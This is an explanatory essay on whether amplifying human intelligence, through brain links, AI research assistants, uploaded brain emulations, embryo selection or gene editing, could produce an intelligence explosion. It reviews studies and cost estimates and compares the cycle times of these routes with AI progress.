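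Linking two people might require fewer connections, because each already has a complete brain. In the BrainNet experiment (2019), Linxing Jiang and colleagues linked three people to play a game like Tetris. Two could see where a falling block had to go, and each looked at one of two flashing lights to vote on whether to rotate it. A computer detected the votes from electrodes on their scalps, then used magnetic pulses to make the third person, who couldn't see the bottom of the screen, perceive a flash of light for "yes". Five groups averaged 81 percent correct. The players exchanged only one bit at a time, though, and could have done better by talking.

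Two people whose brains were joined by a much faster link might still struggle to understand each other. Bostrom points out that each brain develops its own way of representing concepts, so brains have no common format for sending thoughts. People solve this problem by translating their thoughts into shared words, and a direct link would need something better than that translation.

### AI assistants

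Researchers can already use a machine's abilities without an implant. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in Britain and the United States, and nearly half said they used AI every day. On average they reported saving almost seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. Someone who can do 45 hours of work in 38 gets about 18 percent more done. Methylphenidate, which wears off during the day, might add roughly as much on very generous assumptions.

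The time savings may be smaller than they sound. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, notes that the researchers recruited the scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users. Of the scientists who saved time, 46 percent spent more than a quarter of the saved time checking the AI's work. The scientists also estimated their own savings, which people often do badly.

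Saving time on desk work does not make experiments faster. About 44 percent of the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as running experiments and collecting data. About 41 percent had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, while about 25 percent said theirs had shrunk. A computer can check a mathematical proof, but someone has to make a new protein and test it in living cells. James Zou, a Stanford data scientist quoted by Hall, says that laboratories can automate only a few kinds of experiment so far and that work with animals is much harder. Brain enhancement depends heavily on animal experiments and clinical trials, so faster desk work will do little to remove the kind of bottleneck Thorstad describes.

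AI could do more of scientists' work than it does now. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) analysed 207,000 research sessions with the company's AI model. According to 新智元's *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告* (2026), a Chinese summary, Anthropic estimates that scientists who made full use of current AI could hand over 27 to 52 percent of the hours in a new study, with a median of 38 percent. If they spent the saved time on further studies, they could complete about 1.6 times as many. However, *AI Expands Scientists' Impact but Contracts Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) found that AI tools lead researchers towards a narrower range of subjects, so science as a whole may benefit less than individual scientists do.

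### Has the person become more capable?

Engelbart's definition covers a trained person together with their tools, so a scientist with an AI assistant is already amplified under it. If only the person's own mind counts, whether the scientist is amplified depends on how well they think without the assistant.

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) ran this test on nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey. Students with a chatbot solved 48 percent more math practice problems, but on an exam without it, they scored 17 percent lower than students who had never had it. Another group, whose chatbot gave hints instead of answers, did even better in practice and no worse on the exam than students who had never had one. An assistant can therefore improve a person's results while weakening their skills, though careful design can prevent the harm.

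Experienced scientists may be different, since they already have the skills. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. When working out a specific research question, the scientists usually supplied their own idea and asked the AI to refine or evaluate it. When looking for a new direction, they often asked the AI to suggest what to investigate. They followed up on its output after about a third of their requests. The scientists still did much of the thinking, but they were already leaving some of the choice of research topic to the AI.

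This division of labour determines whether AI assistants count as a human route to an intelligence explosion. In Yudkowsky's original example, people with better brains design better interfaces, which improve their brains again. With an assistant, the next improvement comes from building a better AI, and the person may be no more capable in the tenth round than in the first. The feedback loop would then be improving the AI rather than the person, even if people stay involved at every step.

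In 2005, two amateurs with three ordinary computers won a chess tournament against teams that included grandmasters with their own computers, because the amateurs were better at deciding when to trust the machines. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner rarely adds anything.

Research is much less orderly than chess, so scientists may remain useful for longer. But if people with unimproved brains still have to do a third of the work, better assistants can make the team at most three times as fast. To go faster, the team would have to give the machines the remaining work, improve the people's brains, or replace those brains with faster copies.

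## Would uploaded minds set off an explosion?

Uploads, computer emulations of particular people's brains, would be software, so their owners could run them faster, copy them or change how they work. Cheap copies could make the economy grow far faster than it ever has, even if no copy were smarter than the original person. Intelligence would rise only if someone learned to redesign the copies. Nobody has uploaded even a fly, although in 2026 researchers got a simulated fly to find the source of a smell using little more than a map of a real fly's wiring.

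### Scanning, translating and running a brain

To scan a brain, technicians preserve it chemically, cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software traces every neuron from slice to slice to produce a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. According to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025), the images of one human brain would take up 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, enough to fill at least two billion one-terabyte drives. A newer method, expansion microscopy, swells the tissue with a gel until ordinary light microscopes can see the connections. Like the first method, it destroys the brain, but it also lets researchers stain particular proteins, which electron microscopes mostly can't distinguish.

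Turning the map into a working model is harder. A connectome shows where neurons connect, but not exactly how strong each connection is, how each neuron responds to its inputs, or how the connections change with experience. Researchers can work out some of this from recordings of living brains, but nobody has yet recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once. Even for the worm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, the best recordings cover about half.

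The rules of learning may be the hardest part to get right. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 forum memo written with help from an AI model, points out that most brain models keep their connections fixed. An upload built this way might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it couldn't form new memories, so it would be useless as a scientist. Learning rules that were slightly wrong could be almost as bad. Small chemical changes, such as those from a sleeping pill or a missed night's sleep, already affect memory and mood, and according to the memo, an inaccurate upload might be "effectively drunk or insane".

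Running the model takes a lot of computing power, but this is probably the easiest of the three steps. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons, the number in a human brain, on about 14,000 graphics processors (GPUs). Schons reports in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026) that the simulation ran at 1/120 of natural speed and covered about five minutes of brain time. The team had no map of human wiring, so they estimated it from a scan of one author's brain, at a resolution far too low to show single cells. They also gave each neuron only about 600 connections, a tenth to a fifth of the real number.

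The Fudan model had as many neurons as a human brain, but it didn't copy any particular person's brain. Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish a simulation, which only has to produce the right outputs, from an emulation, which has to produce them through the same internal causes as the original. A chatbot trained on someone's diary could imitate the writer's style. But if asked about a childhood memory the diary never mentions, the chatbot would probably make one up, while an emulation of the writer would either have the memory or know that it didn't.

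### A fly that follows smells

The fruit fly is the most advanced case. Philip Shiu and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned a map of more than 125,000 fly neurons into a simple model. They gave every neuron the same properties and set the strength of each connection by the number of synapses in the map. When they activated the sugar-sensing neurons, the model correctly predicted which other neurons respond to taste.

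Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, used Shiu's settings with a larger map that includes the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. They put the network of 172,433 neurons in a simulated body and released it in nine arenas with 32 sources of smell hidden behind walls. Without any training, the fly reached 95 percent of the sources. When the researchers shuffled the wiring but kept each neuron's number of connections, it reached 18 percent, and a random walk at the same speed reached about 7 percent. Most of the fly's success therefore depended on which neurons were connected to which.

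The simulated fly still lacked a great deal. The researchers wrote a rule that converted the firing of its motor neurons into forward steps, so the network steered the body without having to coordinate each leg. A smell activated 68 percent of the cells that store smell memories, compared with 5 to 10 percent in a real fly. The fly could learn to avoid a particular smell only after the researchers cut the output of one class of neurons to 15 percent of its original strength. The neuron that triggers a fly's escape jump also failed to pass on its signal, because in real flies it relies partly on electrical junctions that the map doesn't show. The researchers had to add those by hand.

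Other fly projects have attracted bigger claims. In March 2026, the start-up Eon Systems announced that it had connected an emulated fly brain to a virtual body, and The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that the system produced several behaviours. The company's own *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) calls the fly "very much a work-in-progress". In September, researchers released a map of a male fly's whole central nervous system, with over 166,000 neurons, and hobbyists soon had it playing Doom and Super Mario 64, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault examined these demonstrations in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) and concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". He found that most of them did not use the fly's own wiring to connect the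 senses to movement. One that appeared to play a music game had learned a single song and hardly used its eyes.

Mineault also gives a reason not to expect the same success with people. Fly brains are very similar from one fly to the next, and their wiring determines much of what they do. In the mammalian cortex, much more depends on learning. A model without learning rules can therefore guide a fly to a smell, but it would leave out most of what makes a scientist useful.

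### What a human brain would cost

No one has mapped a whole mouse brain. The largest detailed map, which a consortium published in 2025, covers a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2 percent of the brain, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. People have checked only a small fraction of the neurons by hand. The consortium had also recorded activity in the same tissue while the mouse was alive, so the data are unusually valuable for studying how structure produces function. Researchers used such recordings to train an AI model that predicts how the mouse's neurons respond to new videos, but the model is a simulation in Zanichelli's sense because it learned the responses without copying the wiring.

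Mapping brains is quickly getting cheaper. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that checking the map of one mouse brain by hand would cost $7 billion to $21 billion. Google has since developed a program that cuts human checking about 80-fold, and Schons now thinks the whole map could take five years and cost about $100 million. The table gives his rough estimates for emulations.

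| | Fruit fly | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons in the brain | 140,000 | 70 million | 86 billion |
| Largest detailed map | whole brain | 0.2 percent | under a millionth |
| Hardware for a simple model | a gaming computer | 20 GPUs | 20,000 GPUs |
| Cost of first emulation | about $100 million | about $1 billion | tens of billions |
| Possible date | 3 to 8 years | 2030s | late 2040s |

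Schons calls the mouse and human figures optimistic. He says the costs could easily be ten times higher, and the human emulation could take another 20 to 50 years. Even the cost of scanning is very uncertain. The forum memo estimates that a human scan would cost about $4 billion with 16,000 improved light microscopes running for a year, or about $100 billion with electron microscopes.

### Faster, more numerous or redesigned

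Engineers could use uploads to speed up research by running each one faster, making more of them, or changing how they think. A simple way to compare these methods is to multiply the number of uploads by their speed and ability. A hundred uploads running at five times human speed do as much thinking in a year as 500 people of the same ability, if they never get in each other's way.

The speed of uploads may be limited at first. A detailed brain model has to update every neuron about 10,000 times per second of brain time, and all the processors have to finish one update before starting the next. At human speed, that leaves 100 microseconds for each update. The memo estimates that the calculation alone would take about 11 microseconds on 20,000 current GPUs, before any communication between processors. Five times human speed looks feasible, but ten times doesn't. Better hardware could raise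 the limit, and *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson 1994) imagines uploads running 260 times faster than people on computers built from molecular machinery. It also warns that a mind might lose the ability to learn, or go mad, after a few hundred years of experience, which an upload at that speed would reach in about a year.

Copying an uploaded mind saves the two decades it takes to raise and educate a scientist. If a good neuroscientist agreed to be uploaded, a laboratory could have a thousand neuroscientists as soon as it had the computers to run them. But they would all have the same knowledge and habits of thought. Hanson expected this to matter little in contract law and more in work that depends on creativity, which presumably includes finding new ways to improve brains.

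Neither method makes an individual mind smarter. The copies could check a thousand ideas at once, and a faster upload would get through its own ideas sooner, but a problem that is beyond the original scientist may be beyond every upload too. Only redesign creates the loop that Good and Vinge described. Faster and more numerous uploads would help with that work but wouldn't guarantee its success.

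### Hanson's em economy

Hanson's forecast depends mainly on copying. He compared uploading to porting, in which programmers move software to a new type of computer without rewriting it. They need to know how the old machine carried out basic instructions, but not how the software works. Likewise, engineers could copy a brain if they had good models of its small parts, even if they didn't understand how the whole brain thinks. Hanson therefore thought that uploads, or ems, might arrive before anyone could design a human-level intelligence from scratch.

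Hanson's example is an uploaded contract lawyer. A lender offers to pay for the hardware to run a copy of her, and the copy will repay the loan from its wages. If she thinks the copy's life would be worth living, she agrees. Other lenders do the same, and the number of uploaded lawyers keeps growing until wages fall to the lowest amount that any capable upload will accept. Only a few people need to be willing, because each can be copied any number of times. He expected wages to fall for ordinary humans too, but he thought total wealth would rise so much that people who owned shares or other assets could still become richer.

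Uploaded minds would speed up growth by removing a bottleneck, since the number of workers cannot be increased as quickly as the number of machines. If labour accounts for two-thirds of production, as economists commonly assume, doubling equipment alone raises output by only about 26 percent, while doubling both equipment and workers doubles output.

Suppose the hardware for one em costs $50,000, its tools cost another $50,000, and each em earns $100,000 a year after paying for its electricity and repairs. If the owners spend all the earnings on more ems and tools, the workforce doubles every year. A thousand ems become about a million in ten years, although none of them is smarter than the first. If the hardware then fell to $5,000, each new em and its tools would cost $55,000, and the workforce would double in under seven months. Even if the hardware were free, doubling would take six months,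 because each new em would still need tools.

Hanson expected much faster growth than this. In *The Age of Em*, he guesses that the em economy might double every month or so, in line with his reading of earlier jumps in growth. Doubling that fast would also require factories that could reproduce themselves within weeks and enough energy and raw materials, so copying labour is necessary for his forecast but does not guarantee it. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?*, an article about the book, gives speed and copying as the two reasons ems might become very powerful.

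Uploads would be far too expensive to run on current hardware. The memo estimates that an hour of an upload's thinking would cost $8,000 to $40,000, compared with about $200 for an hour of a senior professional's work. If computing power per dollar doubled every two years, closing that gap would take 11 to 15 years, and price would then be a smaller obstacle than scanning and modelling the brain. It could take longer, because the main expense is memory, which tends to improve more slowly than processors.

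This forecast fits Hanson's doubts about self-improving minds, because both depend on the same view of the brain. In the extract that Muehlhauser reproduced, Hanson compares brains to cities and ecosystems, in which the overall design matters less than "a mass of capable detail". A scan could capture that detail without anyone understanding it. But if a brain works well because of countless small features, engineers are unlikely to find one change that makes it much smarter. In 1994 Hanson expected uploads to remain nearly unmodified until people could build competitive AI or knew enough about the brain's organisation to change it substantially. He would not predict much beyond that point.

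### Would engineers soon improve them?

Critics of this view can reply that uploads would be by far the easiest human minds to experiment on. A neuroscientist could go back to a saved copy if a change did harm. She could also make two identical copies, change one, give both the same problems and measure every neuron. In a drug trial, she would have to compare volunteers who all differ.

She could also try many changes without understanding any of them. Suppose she makes a thousand copies and gives each a different small adjustment, such as a change in how quickly certain synapses strengthen. Most adjustments are harmful, so the average effect is a loss of 5 IQ points, with a standard deviation of 3. The best of the thousand should still be nearly 5 points better than the original, if her tests are accurate enough to identify it. She could then copy that one and repeat the process.

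Hanson had described the same method himself in 1994, when he suggested that people might combine crude changes, such as the equivalent of drugs, with "the ability to rerun experiments from identical starting points". He was writing about changing what uploads want, so that they would accept hard lives and low pay, and he didn't advocate it. But the method would work just as well for improving reasoning if suitable changes exist, and by 1998 he expected some easy ones.

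Algernon's law would still count against simple adjustments, but engineers could also make changes that living brains can't accommodate, such as adding more neurons than any skull can hold. They would have to work out where to connect the extra neurons.

Copying ems could offset some of the growing difficulty of redesigning them, as hiring more researchers has done for chips. Even with a difficulty exponent of 2, if the number of ems working on the problem doubled every month, their ability could eventually double every month too, though duplicated work and slow experiments would slow their progress. Hanson's growth explosion might still lead to an intelligence explosion, even if he is right that improvements keep getting harder.

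The first experiments would be expensive. At the memo's estimate of $40,000 an hour per upload, running a thousand uploads for a week would cost $6.7 billion and use about half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2026. The experiments also face a strong moral objection. If uploads are conscious, the neuroscientist would be creating hundreds of people with damaged minds to find one who was slightly smarter.

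### Partial success

Research on uploading might produce a non-human AI before it produces an upload. An upload requires all of an accurate scan, correct models of many types of neuron and the right learning rules, while an AI designer might need only one of these. For instance, if neuroscientists discovered how the cortex learns so much from so few examples, engineers could use the method in an AI years before anyone could scan a human brain. Bostrom raised this concern in *Superintelligence*, where he called such brain-inspired AI neuromorphic.

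*Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) describes a small example that already exists, an AI controller for a simulated fly that uses the fly's connectome as its architecture. Minnick and colleagues note that this controller learned to move the body through training, whereas their own ran the wiring unchanged. The trained controller's designers needed only a wiring map to start from and did not have to reproduce how a real fly's neurons behave.

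The objection matters less than it did when brain science looked like a likely source of human-level AI. The memo estimates that spending $100 million on emulation would bring advanced AI forward by only about a day. AI companies have made rapid progress without copying brains, and powerful AI will almost certainly exist before human uploads do. This undermines Hanson's assumption that nothing else could do the ems' work as cheaply. The 20,000 GPUs needed for one upload could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model.

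### Is an upload still a human brain?

Current scanning methods destroy the brain, so the person who volunteers does not become smarter. Chalmers thinks that replacing neurons gradually, while the person stays awake, would have the best chance of preserving their identity, but nobody knows how to do that. Whether the upload is the same person matters enormously to the volunteer, but it has much less bearing on whether an explosion happens, which depends on what the upload can do.

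An accurate upload would reason as the original did, and its abilities would come from human evolution and a human education, so it is reasonable to call it a human mind on different hardware. If engineers then improved its memory, it would be an amplified human mind in much the same sense as a person with edited genes. However, Schons expects the first human emulations to combine data from many brains, which would make them generic humans instead of copies of anyone. They might be excellent for studying the brain but would not have any particular scientist's expertise.

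The description becomes harder to defend as the changes accumulate. To save computing power, engineers might train an ordinary neural network to imitate an upload's behaviour, which would turn an emulation back into a simulation. They might also replace brain regions one by one with purpose-built software that worked better. Improving the result would then be AI research, even though it started as a copy of a human brain.

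## How quickly could smarter people produce still smarter people?

Engineers might be able to test a change to an uploaded brain in days, but no uploaded brains exist. Drugs and implants have to go through long trials, and a child with improved genes has to grow up before joining the research. Smarter people would probably do that research faster, since mathematically gifted children later produce far more science than average. But even if all parents chose the best of ten embryos, average IQ would rise by only about 2.4 points a decade, slightly less than it rose in the twentieth century without any selection.

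### How much more research do smarter people do?

The best long-term evidence comes from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which the psychologist Julian Stanley started at Johns Hopkins University in 1971. Children of 12 or 13 who were in the top 3 percent on ordinary school tests took the SAT, an American university entrance exam meant for students four or five years older (Lubinski and Benbow, *Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth After 35 Years*). Unlike school tests, the SAT is hard enough to separate exceptional children from bright ones. More than 5,000 people have taken part, and Lubinski, Benbow and colleagues (2023), in *Composing Meaningful Lives*, followed 334 of the most gifted to the age of 50.

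Twenty years after the exam, 30 percent of the children who had scored in the top 1 in 200 had a doctorate, counting degrees in law and medicine. The figure was 50 percent for those in the top 1 in 10,000, and is about 1 percent for Americans overall. Lubinski and Benbow (2021), in *Intellectual Precocity*, found no level of ability beyond which additional ability stopped helping. They divided 2,300 participants, all from the top 1 percent, into quarters by their scores at 13. The top quarter did much better than the bottom quarter on rare achievements such as doctorates, scientific papers and patents.

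The patent figures suggest roughly how much research output rises with IQ. About 15 percent of the top 1-in-10,000 group held a patent, compared with 1 percent of Americans. The group's estimated IQs were around 160 or higher, at least 60 points above average. If every 15 points multiplied the chance of holding a patent by the same factor, that factor would be nearly two. *When Lightning Strikes Twice* (2016) covers 259 equally gifted people whom Duke University had identified as children. Nine percent of them held patents, which gives a factor of about 1.7.

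*Finding Young Einsteins* (Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang, 2024) cites a study that found a similar result for a whole population, using the Finnish army's entrance test. Being in the top tenth on IQ raised the chance of becoming an inventor by 2 to 3 percentage points, from an average of 1 percent. It is therefore reasonable to guess that research output doubles with every 15 IQ points.

The comparison is probably generous, because these figures mostly show who becomes an inventor, not how fast an inventor works. Gifted children also tend to have educated parents, and many in Stanley's study took accelerated courses arranged through the study. Lubinski and Benbow stress that outstanding scientists also need unusual commitment and a strong interest in the work. If those traits tend to accompany high ability, a treatment that raised only ability would achieve less than the comparison suggests.

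The kind of ability matters too. When Lubinski and Benbow's colleagues followed 563 participants for 35 years, verbal and mathematical scores explained 10.5 percent of the differences in the type of creative work people did, such as patents or papers in the humanities. Adding a test of spatial ability, the skill of picturing and rotating shapes, raised this to 18 percent. Herasight's score for choosing embryos was based mainly on a short test of verbal and numerical reasoning, so it may miss some of what makes a good inventor.

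Results from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students, give a better measure of how ability affects researchers' output. *Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaulé, 2018) tracked all 4,710 people who competed between 1981 and 2000. Each extra point, out of 42, was associated with 2.6 percent more mathematical papers and 4.5 percent more citations later in life. High scorers were more likely to become mathematicians, and those who did were more productive than mathematicians who had scored lower.

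Winning a medal might itself have given students opportunities, so Agarwal and Gaulé compared students who just made the cutoff for a medal with students who just missed it. The two groups did about equally well afterwards, which suggests the medal itself made little difference. But the comparison cannot separate inborn talent from years of practice, and an embryo's genes would supply only the talent.

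Opportunity had a surprisingly large effect. In the published version of their paper, Agarwal and Gaulé report that competitors from low-income countries produced 34 percent fewer papers and received 56 percent fewer citations than those from rich countries with the same score. They calculate that closing the gap for developing countries would increase the whole group's papers by about 10 percent and its citations by about 17 percent. Scholarships could start to narrow that gap within a few years without any brain enhancement.

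### Do a few exceptional people drive progress?

If a small number of brilliant people make most discoveries, a few thousand enhanced scientists could greatly speed up the next round of enhancement. Agarwal and colleagues matched participants in five science Olympiads against 2,124 winners of major scientific prizes awarded between 2010 and 2023. About one in 56 gold medallists in the mathematics Olympiad had won such a prize, roughly 40 times the rate among former MIT undergraduates.

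Former Olympiad competitors had won 5 percent of all the prizes, and former mathematics competitors had won 12.6 percent of the mathematics prizes. These are large shares for contests that admit at most a couple of thousand teenagers a year. The study found only one prize-winner from the chemistry Olympiad and none from the biology Olympiad. The biology contest began only in 1990 and prizes often come late in a career, so the gap with mathematics may narrow. Still, the evidence that exceptional talent matters is strongest in mathematics, which requires little equipment, while brain enhancement depends on laboratories.

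Research on the deaths of eminent life scientists gives some idea of how much one person matters. Pierre Azoulay and colleagues (2010) studied 112 who died unexpectedly and found that their collaborators' quality-adjusted output fell by 5 to 8 percent and stayed lower. A later study by Azoulay's team found that outsiders then moved into the dead scientists' fields and published more there. Stars clearly help the people around them, but others partly fill the gap, which supports Hanson's view that research doesn't depend on a few geniuses. These studies don't show what would happen if biology gained ten thousand such people, or one far more able than anyone alive.

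Most enhanced people would also choose work other than improving brains. By about age 40, only 7.5 percent of the top 1-in-10,000 group in Stanley's study had tenure at a research-intensive university. Other participants included a vice president of a Fortune 500 company and a producer of 500 musical productions. If enhanced children made similar choices, about 75 in a thousand would become research professors, and perhaps only a handful would study how to improve brains.

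Those few would still have to wait for experiments. Suppose that developing a treatment takes four years of thinking and laboratory work and eight years of trials. Researchers who think twice as fast would finish in ten years instead of twelve, and those who think ten times as fast would finish in 8.4. They would also need money and volunteers for the trials.

Smarter researchers could avoid some of the waiting. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach patients, so a team that was better at predicting which would work could avoid years of failed attempts. But the team would still have to run the successful trial, and it takes at least five years to learn what a drug does to people who take it for five years.

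### The cycle time of each route

The table gives rough times for one full round, from starting work on an improvement to having improved minds at work on the next. These times apply only if the method works, which is unproven for most routes.

| Route | One round | What biology fixes | What could shrink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | 10 to 15 years | years of watching for slow harms | discovery, failed trials, approval |
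| Implant | about 10 years | healing, and time for the brain to adapt | design, manufacturing, approval |
| Selected or edited child | 25 to 30 years | pregnancy and at least 12 years of growing up | schooling and research training |
| Several generations in a dish, then a child | 26 to 32 years | the same, plus time for cells to grow | number of laboratory steps, training |
| Upload | days to months, once one exists | nothing after the brain scan | computing, testing, legal limits |

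The drug figure is typical of ordinary medicines. A memory test takes an hour, so researchers could find out quickly whether a drug had some effect, but they would need much longer to learn whether it was safe and its effect lasted. Neuralink took ten years from its founding to reach a pivotal trial. Its next device may take less time because the company already has a surgical robot and experience with regulators.

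Producing smarter children is the slowest route by far. A participant in *Fast takeoff in biological intelligence*, an online debate about gene editing, argued that this alone rules out a fast loop, because enhanced people have to grow up before they can design the next improvement, and even twelve years would be optimistic. Another participant correctly pointed out that the wait ends once they can think better than the previous generation, whether or not they have become parents, but this doesn't shorten the wait much. Brains with greater abilities might even take longer to mature.

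Selecting embryos over several generations in the laboratory would avoid only part of the delay. The first child would start from a much higher level of intelligence, but would still need about as long as anyone else to become a scientist.

Training is the part of childhood most likely to get shorter. In Stanley's summer programmes, children in the top 1 in 200 could finish a full high school course in three weeks, and children in the top 1 in 10,000 could learn at least twice as much in that time. If enhanced children finished their doctorates at 20 instead of 28, a round would take about 21 years. A round of less than 13 years would require changing how fast human brains develop, and nobody knows how to do that safely.

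A child conceived in 2026 who trained until 28 would start research in about 2055. If that researcher immediately found a better way to choose embryos, the first children to benefit would start work in about 2084. In *Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge expects a "biosingularity" in the last decades of this century. At this pace, only two generations of enhanced researchers would have started work by the end of the century.

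### How many IQ points per decade?

Nucleus projects a gain of 7.2 IQ points from choosing the best of ten embryos. If every child were selected this way and generations were 30 years apart, average IQ would rise by 2.4 points a decade. That is close to the twentieth-century rise of about 3 points a decade. But much of the earlier rise probably came from familiarity with abstract puzzles, whereas embryo selection should raise general ability.

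The next table shows how the result changes with the number of parents who take part. The third row uses the gain of about 3 points that couples could expect with five embryos and normal losses.

| Gain per selected child | Share of children selected | Rise in average IQ per decade |
|---|---|---|
| 7.2 points | 100 percent | 2.4 |
| 7.2 points | 2 percent | 0.05 |
| 3 points | 2 percent | 0.02 |
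| 50 points | 100 percent | 16.7 |
| 50 points | 2 percent | 0.33 |

Two percent of American babies are born through IVF. If all their parents chose the best of ten embryos, and nobody else did, raising the national average by 7.2 points would take 50 generations, or 1,500 years.

Universal selection would raise IQ steadily even if the selected children never worked on the method, because each generation of embryos brings new mixtures of genes. An improvement loop begins only if smarter geneticists make the next generation's gain larger. With ten embryos per couple, a perfect score would add 12.6 points per generation, or 4.2 points a decade, so even geneticists of unlimited ability could not quite double the rate without finding a different method.

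A 50-point gain, which would require several rounds of selection in the laboratory or about a hundred perfect edits, would make much more difference. If 2 percent of American children received it, the national average would rise by only one point, but about 45,000 of those children each year would have IQs above 145, compared with about 5,000 American children now. The number of people capable of very difficult research would grow about tenfold, which matters more for an improvement loop than the average does. Low uptake is therefore a much weaker objection to strong enhancement than to weak enhancement.

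The growth in research speed depends on how much faster people work for each IQ point they gain. If every 15 points doubles a person's speed, universal embryo selection would double the speed of the average researcher in about 62 years, a growth rate of 1.1 percent a year. A gain of 50 points in every generation would double it every nine years, but this assumes that people with IQs of 150 could have children with IQs of 200, and that speed keeps doubling far beyond any ability psychologists have measured. Ability would still be finite at every date, because each round would include a childhood, and any fixed delay between rounds has this effect.

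### Would the loop keep going?

In *SRG 4*, a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, one member rewrote Good's argument with an "ultraintelligent person" in place of the machine. Another member replied by imagining a wasp that was far cleverer than every other wasp but still couldn't build a simple computer, let alone a greater intelligence. By this analogy, the best improver of minds so far might still be unable to make the next improvement. A third member added that even a person well beyond the greatest mathematicians could not become an expert in every field at once, because each field takes time to learn.

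The economist Bryan Caplan thinks the evidence already counts against such a loop. In a 2013 Econlib post, he observed that adults with high IQs generally don't get smarter over time, and neither do people who spend their lives studying intelligence. "If they can't do it, who can?" he asked. He also argued that self-reinforcing processes eventually level off, so each gain in intelligence should be smaller than the last.

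The best reply came from a commenter named Carl, who pointed out that intelligence researchers have had no way to edit their own genes, so their failure to make themselves smarter doesn't show that better tools would fail. Similarly, doctors who studied infections in 1850 were about as likely to die of one as anyone else, but that was poor evidence that antibiotics wouldn't work. Carl also expected progress to level off only after people had passed the present human range. No living person has all the genetic variants that raise intelligence, and a tenfold increase in neurons would give a brain far more than any has now.

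Caplan's observation is still useful because it would hold for the genetic route even if that route succeeded. A geneticist who found a much better way to select embryos would be no smarter afterwards, and only the next generation would benefit. This is the main difference between embryo selection and an AI system's rewriting of its own program.

The physicist Stephen Hsu made the best-known case for very large genetic gains. In a 2014 article, he estimated that a person with the favourable version of every relevant variant might be about 100 standard deviations above average, with an IQ of more than 1,000, though he doubted that IQ had any meaning at that level. *SRG 4* notes that Hsu also guessed geneticists would need data on about a million people to find the variants. Nucleus says it has now used data on more than a million people, but its projections imply that its score captures only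 about a third of the genetic differences between siblings. Either the task is harder than Hsu hoped or the available tests are too crude.

Hsu's estimate indicates how much useful variation there may be, but it doesn't show that using some of it makes the rest easier to use. *Positives of a future with human capability improvement* favours enhancing people over building AI, but accepts that the present gene pool contains a finite number of variants that raise intelligence. Once geneticists had used these, they would have to invent new ones by designing better ways for brains to learn and writing them into DNA. The post predicts that this would be very hard, and notes that brains can't easily grow much larger and that experiments on people would be expensive and possibly immoral or illegal.

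In the growth model, the difficulty exponent would be low while geneticists drew on existing variants, then rise sharply once those ran out. Hsu's supporters could fairly answer that the supply would last a long time. If even a tenth of his 1,000 points were real, those 100 points would be enough to make people smarter than anyone who has ever lived. But at 50 points a round, that gain would take only two rounds, so the result would look more like one large jump than a runaway process.

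Bostrom took an intermediate view in *Superintelligence*. He thought genetic methods might produce a population whose average member was smarter than anyone who has ever lived, but he thought machines could go further. In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* (The Conversation, 2014), he wrote that a machine's ultimate capacity to process information far exceeds that of a biological cortex, "however far enhanced".

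He is probably right that human brains have a lower ceiling than machines, but that ceiling could still be far above anyone alive. A loop could therefore run for several rounds before reaching it. For the next century, the length of childhood is likely to slow the genetic loop more than the brain's ultimate limits.

The philosopher David Pearce (2012), in *The Biointelligence Explosion*, expects people to avoid the delay by editing their own genes as adults. He agrees that improving embryos would be slow, and thinks the gains would take "hundreds and perhaps thousands of years". He expects the explosion later this century, when "biohackers" would use increasingly powerful software to edit their genes, become smarter, and use their new abilities to find further changes. Only a few people would need to understand the genetic code in detail, since everyone else could use the tools they made.

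Pearce acknowledges the difficulties. His main example is *GRIN2B*, a gene that helps brain cells strengthen their connections. Joe Tsien and colleagues gave mice extra copies, and the mice learned better but also seemed more sensitive to pain. Pearce suggests that a second edit might reduce this sensitivity in people, but accepts that such complications would quickly multiply. He says proper trials of radical genetic changes would take decades and ethics committees would probably reject most of them, but he expects biohackers to go ahead without approval.

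Biohackers would save time by avoiding regulators, but they still wouldn't know which edits had worked. Most variants have tiny effects, and the same person's score on a good IQ test can easily differ by several points from one day to the next. To reliably detect a one-point gain, researchers would need to test about 350 people who get the edit and 350 who don't, both before and after treatment. Biohackers could recruit that many volunteers and pool their results, but they would then be running a clinical trial, with most of the delay Pearce hoped to avoid.

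## Does human amplification still matter now that machines are improving so fast?

AI systems help build their successors, so a human route to an intelligence explosion would have to compete with a machine route already under way. The length of the tasks that leading AI models can complete doubles about every four months, while one round of embryo selection takes 25 to 30 years. Unless governments stop AI development, machines will probably be far more capable before a child selected as an embryo today leaves school. The main remaining argument for amplifying people is that smarter people might be able to make AI safe.

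### Months against decades

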